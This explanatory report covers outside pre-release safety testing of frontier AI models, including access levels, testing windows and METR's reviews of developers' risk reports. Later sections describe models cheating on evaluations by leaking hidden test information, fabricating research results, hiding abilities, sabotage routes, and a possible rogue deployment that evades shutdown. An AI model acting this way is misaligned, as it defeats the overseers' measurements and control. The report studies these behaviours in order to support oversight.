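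The evaluators seem to have kept control of their wording. Anthropic set their statements apart from its own text, and UK AISI's statement included a paragraph on the limits of its tests. However, Apollo wrote its statement on Opus 4.6 jointly with Anthropic, so readers cannot know how Apollo alone would have explained its decision. Anthropic also wrote the surrounding text, including the judgement that UK AISI's findings "largely corroborate" Anthropic's.

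UK AISI tested early checkpoints, so readers relied mostly on Anthropic to say how closely these resembled the released models. Anthropic reported that the released version of Opus 4.5 refused somewhat less often than the checkpoint and mentioned being tested somewhat more often. For Opus 4.6, UK AISI confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

Anthropic's work with governments went beyond the short testing windows. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that their findings had led it to change its defences. The same article reports that in September 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release, so even a government tester depends on the company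 for pre-release access.

### What other developers disclosed

The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 AI Safety Index, published in early December 2025, compared what eight developers had disclosed about outside testing. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, collected evidence up to November from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Publication |
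|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo | From September 22 (UK AISI) | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups | Between two and three weeks | After company review for pre-release tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Between three and five weeks | Company staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | More than five weeks | After company review |
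| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Not given | No approval needed after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

On these figures, Anthropic gave outside testers the least time of the four US companies that disclosed testing times. But readers cannot confirm the longer figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 with the testers, because the companies did not name them. Google DeepMind also paid its testers, and its own staff rated the severity of the testers' findings. Anthropic's shorter figures are easier to check because the evaluators are known and UK AISI stated its own dates.

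According to the comparison, OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after the company had put the model into broad internal use, the situation METR had warned about in January 2025. xAI and Z.ai told the Institute that their outside tests had finished before such use.

The Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which does not prove that none took place. METR had tested DeepSeek's R1 after its release without the company's involvement, so at least one outside report on it was public.

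## Written standards for time, access and disclosure, July 2025 to May 2026

On July 10, 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that treats 20 business days as a suitable length for most tests of advanced models. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 the same day. By May 2026, evaluators, developers and researchers had published views on how an outside test should work. They mostly agreed that an evaluator needs more than a chat interface and a few days, but they differed on how much more, and on how much the developer should decide.

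### The EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers companies whose models pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, in practice the most advanced ones. Independent experts drafted it. The Code's chairs call it voluntary in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, but the Act is law, so a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the same duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which gives signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

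Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models in addition to their own staff. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, this answers a long-standing concern about companies evaluating their own models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can skip outside tests if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to an existing one, or if it has made reasonable efforts and found no evaluator. A company that offers three days of access and finds no evaluator willing to accept might claim the second exemption, depending on what regulators accept as a reasonable effort.

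The Code's wording on time is that at least 20 business days "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Charnock and colleagues sometimes treat this as a requirement, but it is weaker than one, because a company could argue that its own case is an exception to "most".

The Code's examples of adequate access go well beyond what evaluators usually received in 2025. They include reasoning traces, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, logits (the raw scores a model gives to each possible next piece of text), activations (the signals inside the model as it works) and gradients (measures of how the model's output would change if its parameters changed). A company must provide what is "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Commission adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least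 state of the art. Charnock and colleagues complain that none of this specifies what a company should give an evaluator in a particular case.

### AEF-1 and the Frontier Model Forum

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a new body for evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1, a standard covering the "minimum operating conditions" for outside tests. The Forum has no legal power over developers, so AEF-1 applies only where the evaluator and the developer accept it.

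AEF-1 uses the same number as the EU Code, but with a different condition. According to AEF-1, as quoted by miclchen, at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for the various stages of testing "substantially novel systems". A small update to an existing model could therefore justify a shorter window under AEF-1.

The Forum asks for enough access to assess the characteristic under test. An evaluator testing whether the public version refuses dangerous requests may need only that version, while one who suspects that a model is hiding an ability needs far more. AEF-1 also recommends that developers share, where relevant, the system prompt, training information, their own earlier results and known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as well, because an attacker could.

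The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published *Third-Party Assessments* on August 4, 2025. It describes what member companies do or have considered "rather than prescribed standards", and it does not bind them. It lists three uses for outsiders: checking the developer's own tests, testing the model with different methods, and adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

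An outsider can check a developer's tests by running them again, which may uncover coding mistakes or results that change when the prompt changes slightly. Doing this properly requires a nearly identical model and full documentation, which the Forum admits are often hard to provide. An outsider can instead review the methods, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. This takes fewer resources but can't catch errors that arise while the tests run. A broader review examines whether the developer's conclusions about safety follow from its evidence.

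The Forum lets developers decide when outsiders test a model and how thoroughly, and says they should consider how close the model is to their danger thresholds. It suggests a limited check may be enough for a model far below those thresholds. This approach has a weakness, because developers usually rely on their own tests to judge how close a model is. If those tests make the model seem further from the thresholds than it is, the developer will also order too little outside testing, and the outsiders will be less likely to discover the mistake.

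### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL1 to AL3) to give "appropriate" a more concrete meaning. They matched the levels to the Code's best practice, state of the art and more innovative methods, with each level adding to the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, reasoning traces, classifiers that can be on or off | System prompt and tools, topics in the training data, statements about internal results, details of safety filters | At least 20 business days |
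| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its next word, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods, tool and sampling settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, more flexible fine-tuning, direct access to the classifiers | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, scaffold design, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

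At AL1, an evaluator can avoid mistaking a refusal or a blocked answer for a lack of knowledge. It can also see when its low score contradicts the internal results the developer reports. Charnock and colleagues consider this level suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. An evaluator that can only send prompts and read answers will still try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and such testing has proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

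AL2 guards against the conclusion that an ability is absent when training has only suppressed it. Fine-tuning can bring such an ability back. It also helps with rare answers, because log-probabilities let an evaluator calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear. The model produces an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its *k* tokens:

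$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Suppose a harmful answer has ten tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it. The probability of the full answer is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An evaluator who only collects answers would need about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the answer's log-probabilities, the evaluator could find its probability in one calculation. That probability is a lower limit on the chance of harmful behaviour, since the model could express the same thing in other words. If the model reasons first, the figure applies only to one reasoning trace.

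At AL3, an evaluator can look for signs that a model is deliberately hiding its ability or has a backdoor that ordinary prompts never trigger. Internal transcripts also help the evaluator tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a weak test. Charnock and colleagues believe this level probably gives the most accurate results, but they found that researchers had shown its value mainly on open models and that no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed one.

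More access can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators with more time and context can repeat a test before reporting a danger. Each of the three kinds of access can only partly make up for a lack of the others. Extra documents help little if a team has only three days to read them. Log-probabilities can make up for some lost time because the evaluator needs fewer runs. Even the complete training data wouldn't make a backdoor easy to find through prompts alone.

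Charnock and colleagues say that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers. They cite companies that provided parts of it, such as fine-tuning on one occasion and classifier scores on another, but no evaluator who received all of it. Their claim that AL1 is the minimum under the Code is also open to doubt. If AL2 is the state of the art, and appropriate measures often have to reach the state of the art, AL1 will often fall short for a new frontier model. Charnock and colleagues also warn that neither best practice nor the state of the art guarantees compliance.

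### Security and cost

Deeper access raises more concerns for developers. An evaluator who works for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. In an extreme case, a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identified seven risks of giving third parties access to frontier AI models: theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work ends. They wrote their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, and 39 experts from developers, evaluators and other organisations contributed.

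They rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. Permission to change a model's internals had the worst ratings, scoring high for tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use and access that outlasts the project. Sending prompts and reading answers was among the safest, but it still rated high for bypassing safeguards and medium for model theft, because a rival can train a copy on a model's answers. Long-term access of this kind also rated medium, because it lets someone collect information gradually. A longer testing window therefore increases security risk as well as staffing costs.

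The evidence for these ratings is thin, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. Their real-world examples include criminals who misused public models and a Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets, but none involves a leak from a pre-release test of a closed model. The closest case is Meta's LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved researchers in 2023 and which then leaked in full on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Those researchers received the model itself, whereas Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work through the developer's servers or on its premises, so that the weights never leave.

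In reply to the risks, Hurel and colleagues propose several layers of protection:

- Technical measures, such as sealed computing environments that prevent anyone from exporting data, and logins that expire automatically. These are the developer's job.
- Procedures, such as security screening, reviews of activity logs and a checklist for closing accounts. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for most of these.
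- Contract terms, such as a duty to report security breaches, and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

One contract term that Hurel and colleagues propose would require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. This would give the developer time to act before the finding leaks, but Hurel and colleagues propose no deadline for the developer to tell anyone else.

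These protections also require money and staff time. Some privacy tools need every party to be online at once, and others are still too slow for very large computations. Companies may have few people who know how to run such systems. Charnock and colleagues respond that shared standards would reduce the time spent negotiating. They also argue that companies already accept voluntary assessments, so the benefits of wider access may outweigh the burden. But this acceptance shows only that companies find the present level of access worthwhile, and it is little evidence about AL2 or AL3.

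Hurel and colleagues adopted the three access levels to give everyone a common vocabulary, but they moved raw reasoning traces and system prompts from AL1, where Charnock and colleagues had put them, to AL2. An evaluator who reported "AL1 access" in mid-2026 would still have had to explain whether that included reasoning traces.

### OpenAI's guidance for evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), dated May 29, advises evaluators mainly on how to test and what to report. OpenAI asks them to state whether a test measures a model's full ability, the strength of its safeguards or its performance against other models, because each purpose needs a different scaffold. A comparison should keep the scaffold the same or choose it from a fixed set, while a test of full ability should use the strongest scaffold that a capable user could reasonably build.

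Results also depend on the token budget. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI wants evaluators to describe such a result as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. For example, an attack that costs $50 per attempt and works 5% of the time costs $1,000 per success on average, which an attacker may find cheap.

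OpenAI also recommends that reports explain how evaluators checked for reward hacking, refusals, sandbagging, faulty tasks and contamination (when a model has seen the answers in training or can look them up), and how each problem affected the score. OpenAI broadly agrees with the EU Code and with Charnock and colleagues on reasoning traces. It says it provides the traces where evaluators need them to assess deception, sandbagging or evaluation awareness, and that METR and Apollo have had this access since GPT-5.

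The clearest conflict is over time. The EU Code makes the developer responsible for providing adequate time, whereas OpenAI's guidance sets no minimum testing window and concentrates on how the evaluator uses the time available. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure", but an evaluator with little time may be unable to avoid it. METR had between 15 days and three weeks with o3 and still expected more elicitation to raise the model's scores. OpenAI's list of things to disclose includes tokens, attempts and running time, but not the length of the evaluator's access or the developer's approval of the text, both of which METR had disclosed in its reports on OpenAI's models.

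OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own programming scaffold, because users are likely to work with it. A baseline can be far below a model's ability. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, had a much shorter time horizon in Codex than in METR's scaffold. A baseline figure is therefore useful next to a stronger result but would mislead readers on its own. OpenAI suggests Codex as one possible shared scaffold for comparing companies' models, which could favour its own models if they have been trained more with it.

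The guidance does not cover tests of whether a model is misaligned, which OpenAI leaves for further work. It would therefore not have solved the problem that led Apollo to withhold an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI makes its disclosure list subject to security and confidentiality concerns but does not say who decides what is too sensitive. By contrast, Canada's AI safety institute argued for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and methods, in a blog post that the UK AI Security Institute summarises. Evaluators would withhold only sensitive details that could help attackers or spoil future tests, such as material on biological weapons or successful jailbreaks.

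### Testing windows against 20 business days

Dividing the number of weekdays in a testing window by 20 gives a rough comparison with the EU Code's figure. The table uses dates from system cards and evaluators' reports, many of them in miclchen's list, and its weekday counts include any public holidays. The tests of o3 took place before the Code existed.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented window | Weekdays | Share of 20 |
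|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11–15 | 55–75% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from September 22 | At most 5 | At most 25% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from November 13 | 6 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | 3 | 15% |
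| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9 | 6 | 30% |

All of these windows are shorter than 20 business days. But miclchen warns that many companies never disclosed how long outside evaluators had, so the list may not represent the industry.

The percentages also depend on how the window is defined. METR's work on GPT-5 took three weeks, but there were 20 weekdays from July 10, when it received the first checkpoint, to August 6, the day before release. Public documents don't show whether METR kept its access throughout. If it did, OpenAI met the 20-day figure on access, even though METR sent its preliminary results on the 17th weekday. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 50% is too high, because METR collected all its main results after OpenAI warned it about a bug in the second week.

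The amount of work done also depends on staffing. Ten people working for three days put in 30 person-days, while one person working for 20 days puts in 20. Preparation matters too, since UK AISI had its scenarios ready for Opus 4.6, whereas Apollo needed new ones. The ratio also doesn't measure depth. METR may have had the same 75% with o3 and GPT-5, but OpenAI gave it far more information about GPT-5.

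A longer window can also make the tested model less like the released one. A developer has to hand over a checkpoint about four weeks before release to give evaluators the full 20 business days, and Charnock and colleagues note that the model may change significantly in that time. Evaluators can reduce this problem by doing most of their work on the early version and repeating the most important tests on the final one.

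## Evaluators review developers' own evidence, October 2025 to May 2026

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published four reviews of the evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to judge the risks of their own models. It read the developers' data and arguments, asked for what was missing, and judged whether the conclusions followed. In February 2025, after testing GPT-4.5 for a week, METR had called checking developers' internal results a promising direction.

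### OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

METR (2025) published the earliest of these reviews on October 23, 2025. It covers experiments in which OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to see whether the model could reach the High level of the Preparedness Framework in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

OpenAI gave METR and other outside reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, on which it had already tried the method. It accepted only recommendations that concerned better elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model's weights.

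METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR counted eight, perhaps because it considered one urgent request only partly met. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all but ProtocolQA among four biology tests, so a model's ProtocolQA score could help determine whether the model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.

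OpenAI partly met METR's request for clear criteria for the High level. It first replied that it decided through "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept to them.

METR originally supported this objection by pointing to differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. METR removed the reference at the request of OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential. METR said its conclusions had not changed, but readers no longer have this evidence for its main remaining objection.

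### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared five days later. Anthropic's report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would take harmful actions on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of their successors. Anthropic examined nine such routes to harm and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

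METR spent nearly ten weeks on the review. It saw the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI answered for GPT-5. METR published the checklist's questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

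In one of those answers, Anthropic wrote that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could also contact other staff privately. By publication it had interviewed one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the answers. One interview is weak evidence that all the answers were right, though it could expose an obvious falsehood.

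METR agreed that the risk was low. It objected to Anthropic's inference that Opus 4 could not hide bad intentions because it could not hide complex reasoning. Recognising a test or keeping quiet about a goal may be simple enough to need no written reasoning, so a model could learn to do either without visible signs. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, given its limited abilities. It also wanted Anthropic to explain how complex an act of sabotage would have to be, since existing models might be capable of sabotage if a company took no precautions. Over successive drafts, METR's list of issues shrank from six significant and 17 minor to three significant and nine minor.

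Anthropic had also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found them small, accurately marked and reasonable. The only redactions that affected METR's assessment concerned the growth in effective compute between models and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared an estimate of the compute growth with METR. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

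### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6

METR (2026) published its next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on March 12, 2026, five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the five passages it had redacted from the public version of the report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

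METR objected mainly to Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looked for signs of dangerous goals. The assessment relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how often the model recognised them as artificial or how this changed its behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. In its time horizon tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it used different equipment and detection methods for the two models.

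Anthropic privately admitted other problems, which METR reported. An automated scan for training environments that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of environments, although a basic human check found nothing more worrying in those. Anthropic's tests on SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can secretly complete a harmful task during ordinary work, also had methodological problems, and Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth and slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained errors.

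Anthropic revised its report on March 3, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues in response. METR published reviews of both versions, so readers can see which issues Anthropic had resolved.

### The survey behind the automated research claim

METR's most critical review concerned one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' work could speed up AI development or other dangerous science. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

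METR began work on March 6. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, details of follow-up conversations with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring for a speedup in AI research. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and scaffold.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
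| Answers to the survey | 11 thought it unlikely, 3 thought it likely and 2 thought it already possible |
| After Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" | 15 put the chance below 50% and one had not answered directly |
| Anthropic's summary | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" |

Anthropic told METR that the remaining employee "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The error changes one answer in 16, but it removed the only exception to a result that Anthropic presented as unanimous. The employee was also one of the five whose first answers had implied a higher risk. METR learned of the missing response only through private correspondence.

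The follow-up could also have biased the result. Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk, so it would have missed any employee who misread the question and wrongly answered "unlikely". METR noted that people may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation. It saw no sign of strong pressure here, but it had only summaries of the exchanges.

Even a unanimous result would have shown little, because the most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1%. The survey's title named the danger level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and a label above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, given its earlier trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity.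 It recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either adding an option below 1% or letting respondents choose any percentage.

METR criticized Anthropic's argument for treating the automation of AI research as an early warning for other sciences without showing that it would come first. METR also criticized the assumption that the danger begins with full automation. It pointed out that AI systems could greatly speed up AI progress by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis, even if people still chose the direction.

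METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's published evidence alone. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. Much of this evidence appeared only after the release, so METR's agreement in May does not show that Anthropic had good enough evidence in February.

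METR published two versions of this review on May 8. It removed the objection about the missing answer from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR advised readers to refer to the original.

On April 29, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report when thezvi discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A review would have mattered more by then because Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

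### What a review can establish

METR could not have learned about the pressure on the reasoning traces, the failed scans or the missing survey answer by testing a model. These facts about the company's work affect how far anyone should trust its conclusions. A reviewer can also see whether redacted passages would change the argument.

However, the reviewer depends on the developer to supply those facts. After the pilot review, METR said it had assumed good faith behind many of Anthropic's claims and warned that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". A dishonest developer could choose which transcripts to share, answer questions narrowly, or have its staff repeat the same false account. Anthropic corrected its answer about the traces after METR pressed it, which is good evidence that questions can uncover an honest mistake but much weaker evidence that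 they would uncover a lie.

Tests are harder to manipulate in this way, particularly after release, when other people can repeat them on the public model. In the automated research review, METR found the flaws in Anthropic's case by reading the evidence, but its confidence in the conclusion came largely from tests and public use.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In METR's reviews, the developer chose the subject and made the case. METR announced a different plan in its *Progress Report* (2025), which covered September to November. It would regularly assess the risk of losing control of AI systems at each company as a whole, then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR published its first Frontier Risk Report on May 19, 2026, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March.

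The companies gave METR access to internal models, their reasoning traces, and non-public information about how they used and controlled AI agents. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, said it helped negotiate the agreements.

The terms gave the companies less power over the text than METR's earlier reviews had.

| METR's review | Company's power over publication | Change during the company's review |
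|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, October 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR removed a reference to a confidential draft |
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text, on an informal understanding that it would check only for confidential information | None |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about training |
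| Automated research, May 2026 | The same as for the Opus 4.6 review | None |

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. A company could therefore withhold a fact that supported an unwelcome conclusion, but not rewrite or block the conclusion. Eleven days earlier, METR had published a review that Anthropic had the right to veto.

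METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

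The evidence of motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. These conclusions cover the four companies together, so they don't show which company had the weakest controls.

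METR wrote that its wider access let it put an upper limit on its estimate of the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It still relied on information from the companies, including statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's first answer about pressure on reasoning traces, in 2025, was a similar assurance.

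## Fuller access and less certain measurements, March to September 2026

In March 2026, METR had limited time to test an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. More time would probably not have narrowed that range much, because METR had too few tasks that the model was likely to fail. Three months later, OpenAI gave METR fuller access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR could not settle on a time horizon for that model.

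### The upper end of METR's scale

METR can locate a model's 50% horizon only if the model fails a good share of the longest tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. The hardest take about 30 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). On May 8, METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart, along with its warning about values above 16 hours.

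Claude Opus 4.6 had already come close to the limit in February. METR estimated about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the result to 8 or 20 hours. He gave the estimate as 14.5 hours, probably the figure from before METR corrected its curve-fitting in March. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

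Longer tasks would extend the scale, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to take part. Lee adds that long tasks are hard to score because people often disagree about whether the work was done well.

In August, METR still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. METR says that it has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it can stand behind, so readers can infer little about the model from the missing estimate. Time for biology tests was still short, with SecureBio getting only eight days with GPT-5.5 before its release.

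### What OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day OpenAI opened the model to a group of "trusted partners". OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and the raw reasoning traces. It also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold, updated answers to questions from METR's Frontier Risk Report, and information about incidents inside the company.

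This access covered much of what evaluators had lacked in 2025, and METR did not list a lack of time among its reasons for doubting the results. METR's difficulty was that the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated in its standard scaffold.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's definition of cheating here includes reward hacking and any strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got a different time horizon for each way of scoring such runs.

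| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example shows how the scoring can matter so much. METR's curve can be rewritten as a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta(\ln h - \ln t)$$

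where *h* is again the 50% horizon and *β* the steepness. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks. In 20 runs on 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 6, fails in 6 and cheats in 8. Its success rate on the long tasks is then 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Drawing the line through the one-hour and 16-hour results gives horizons of 7.4, 16 and 91 hours.

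The 91-hour figure is extrapolated beyond the example's data. The model still succeeds 70% of the time on the longest tasks, so the line reaches 50% only at much longer task lengths. GPT-5.6 Sol's highest estimate was also extrapolated, to about nine times the length of METR's longest tasks.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. As with o3, counting cheating as failure can understate ability, and counting it as success can overstate it. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. If the model cheated mainly where honest work was hardest, the remaining runs would also make it look more capable than it was. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

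Even the lowest estimate depends on how well METR detects cheating, since every hack it misses counts as a success. METR also believes the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can change how often a model cheats.

Some press coverage was less cautious. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* described 11.3 hours as roughly on par with Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Mythos, but the interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide to rank the three models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported the highest cheating rate "ever recorded among all publicly tested models". METR's claim covered only the public models it had tested in one scaffold.

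### What METR still concluded about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it had reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for AI self-improvement. Because METR had no usable time-horizon estimate, it based these judgments on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak evidence about a single model, because a sudden jump would break it, so the judgments rest largely on scores that OpenAI chose to share.

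OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model does not reach even High, the level below Critical, for self-improvement. METR's judgement is compatible with this but does not confirm it. At the limited launch, Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the card acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR's report does not mention fabricated results, so OpenAI told the public more about this than METR did.

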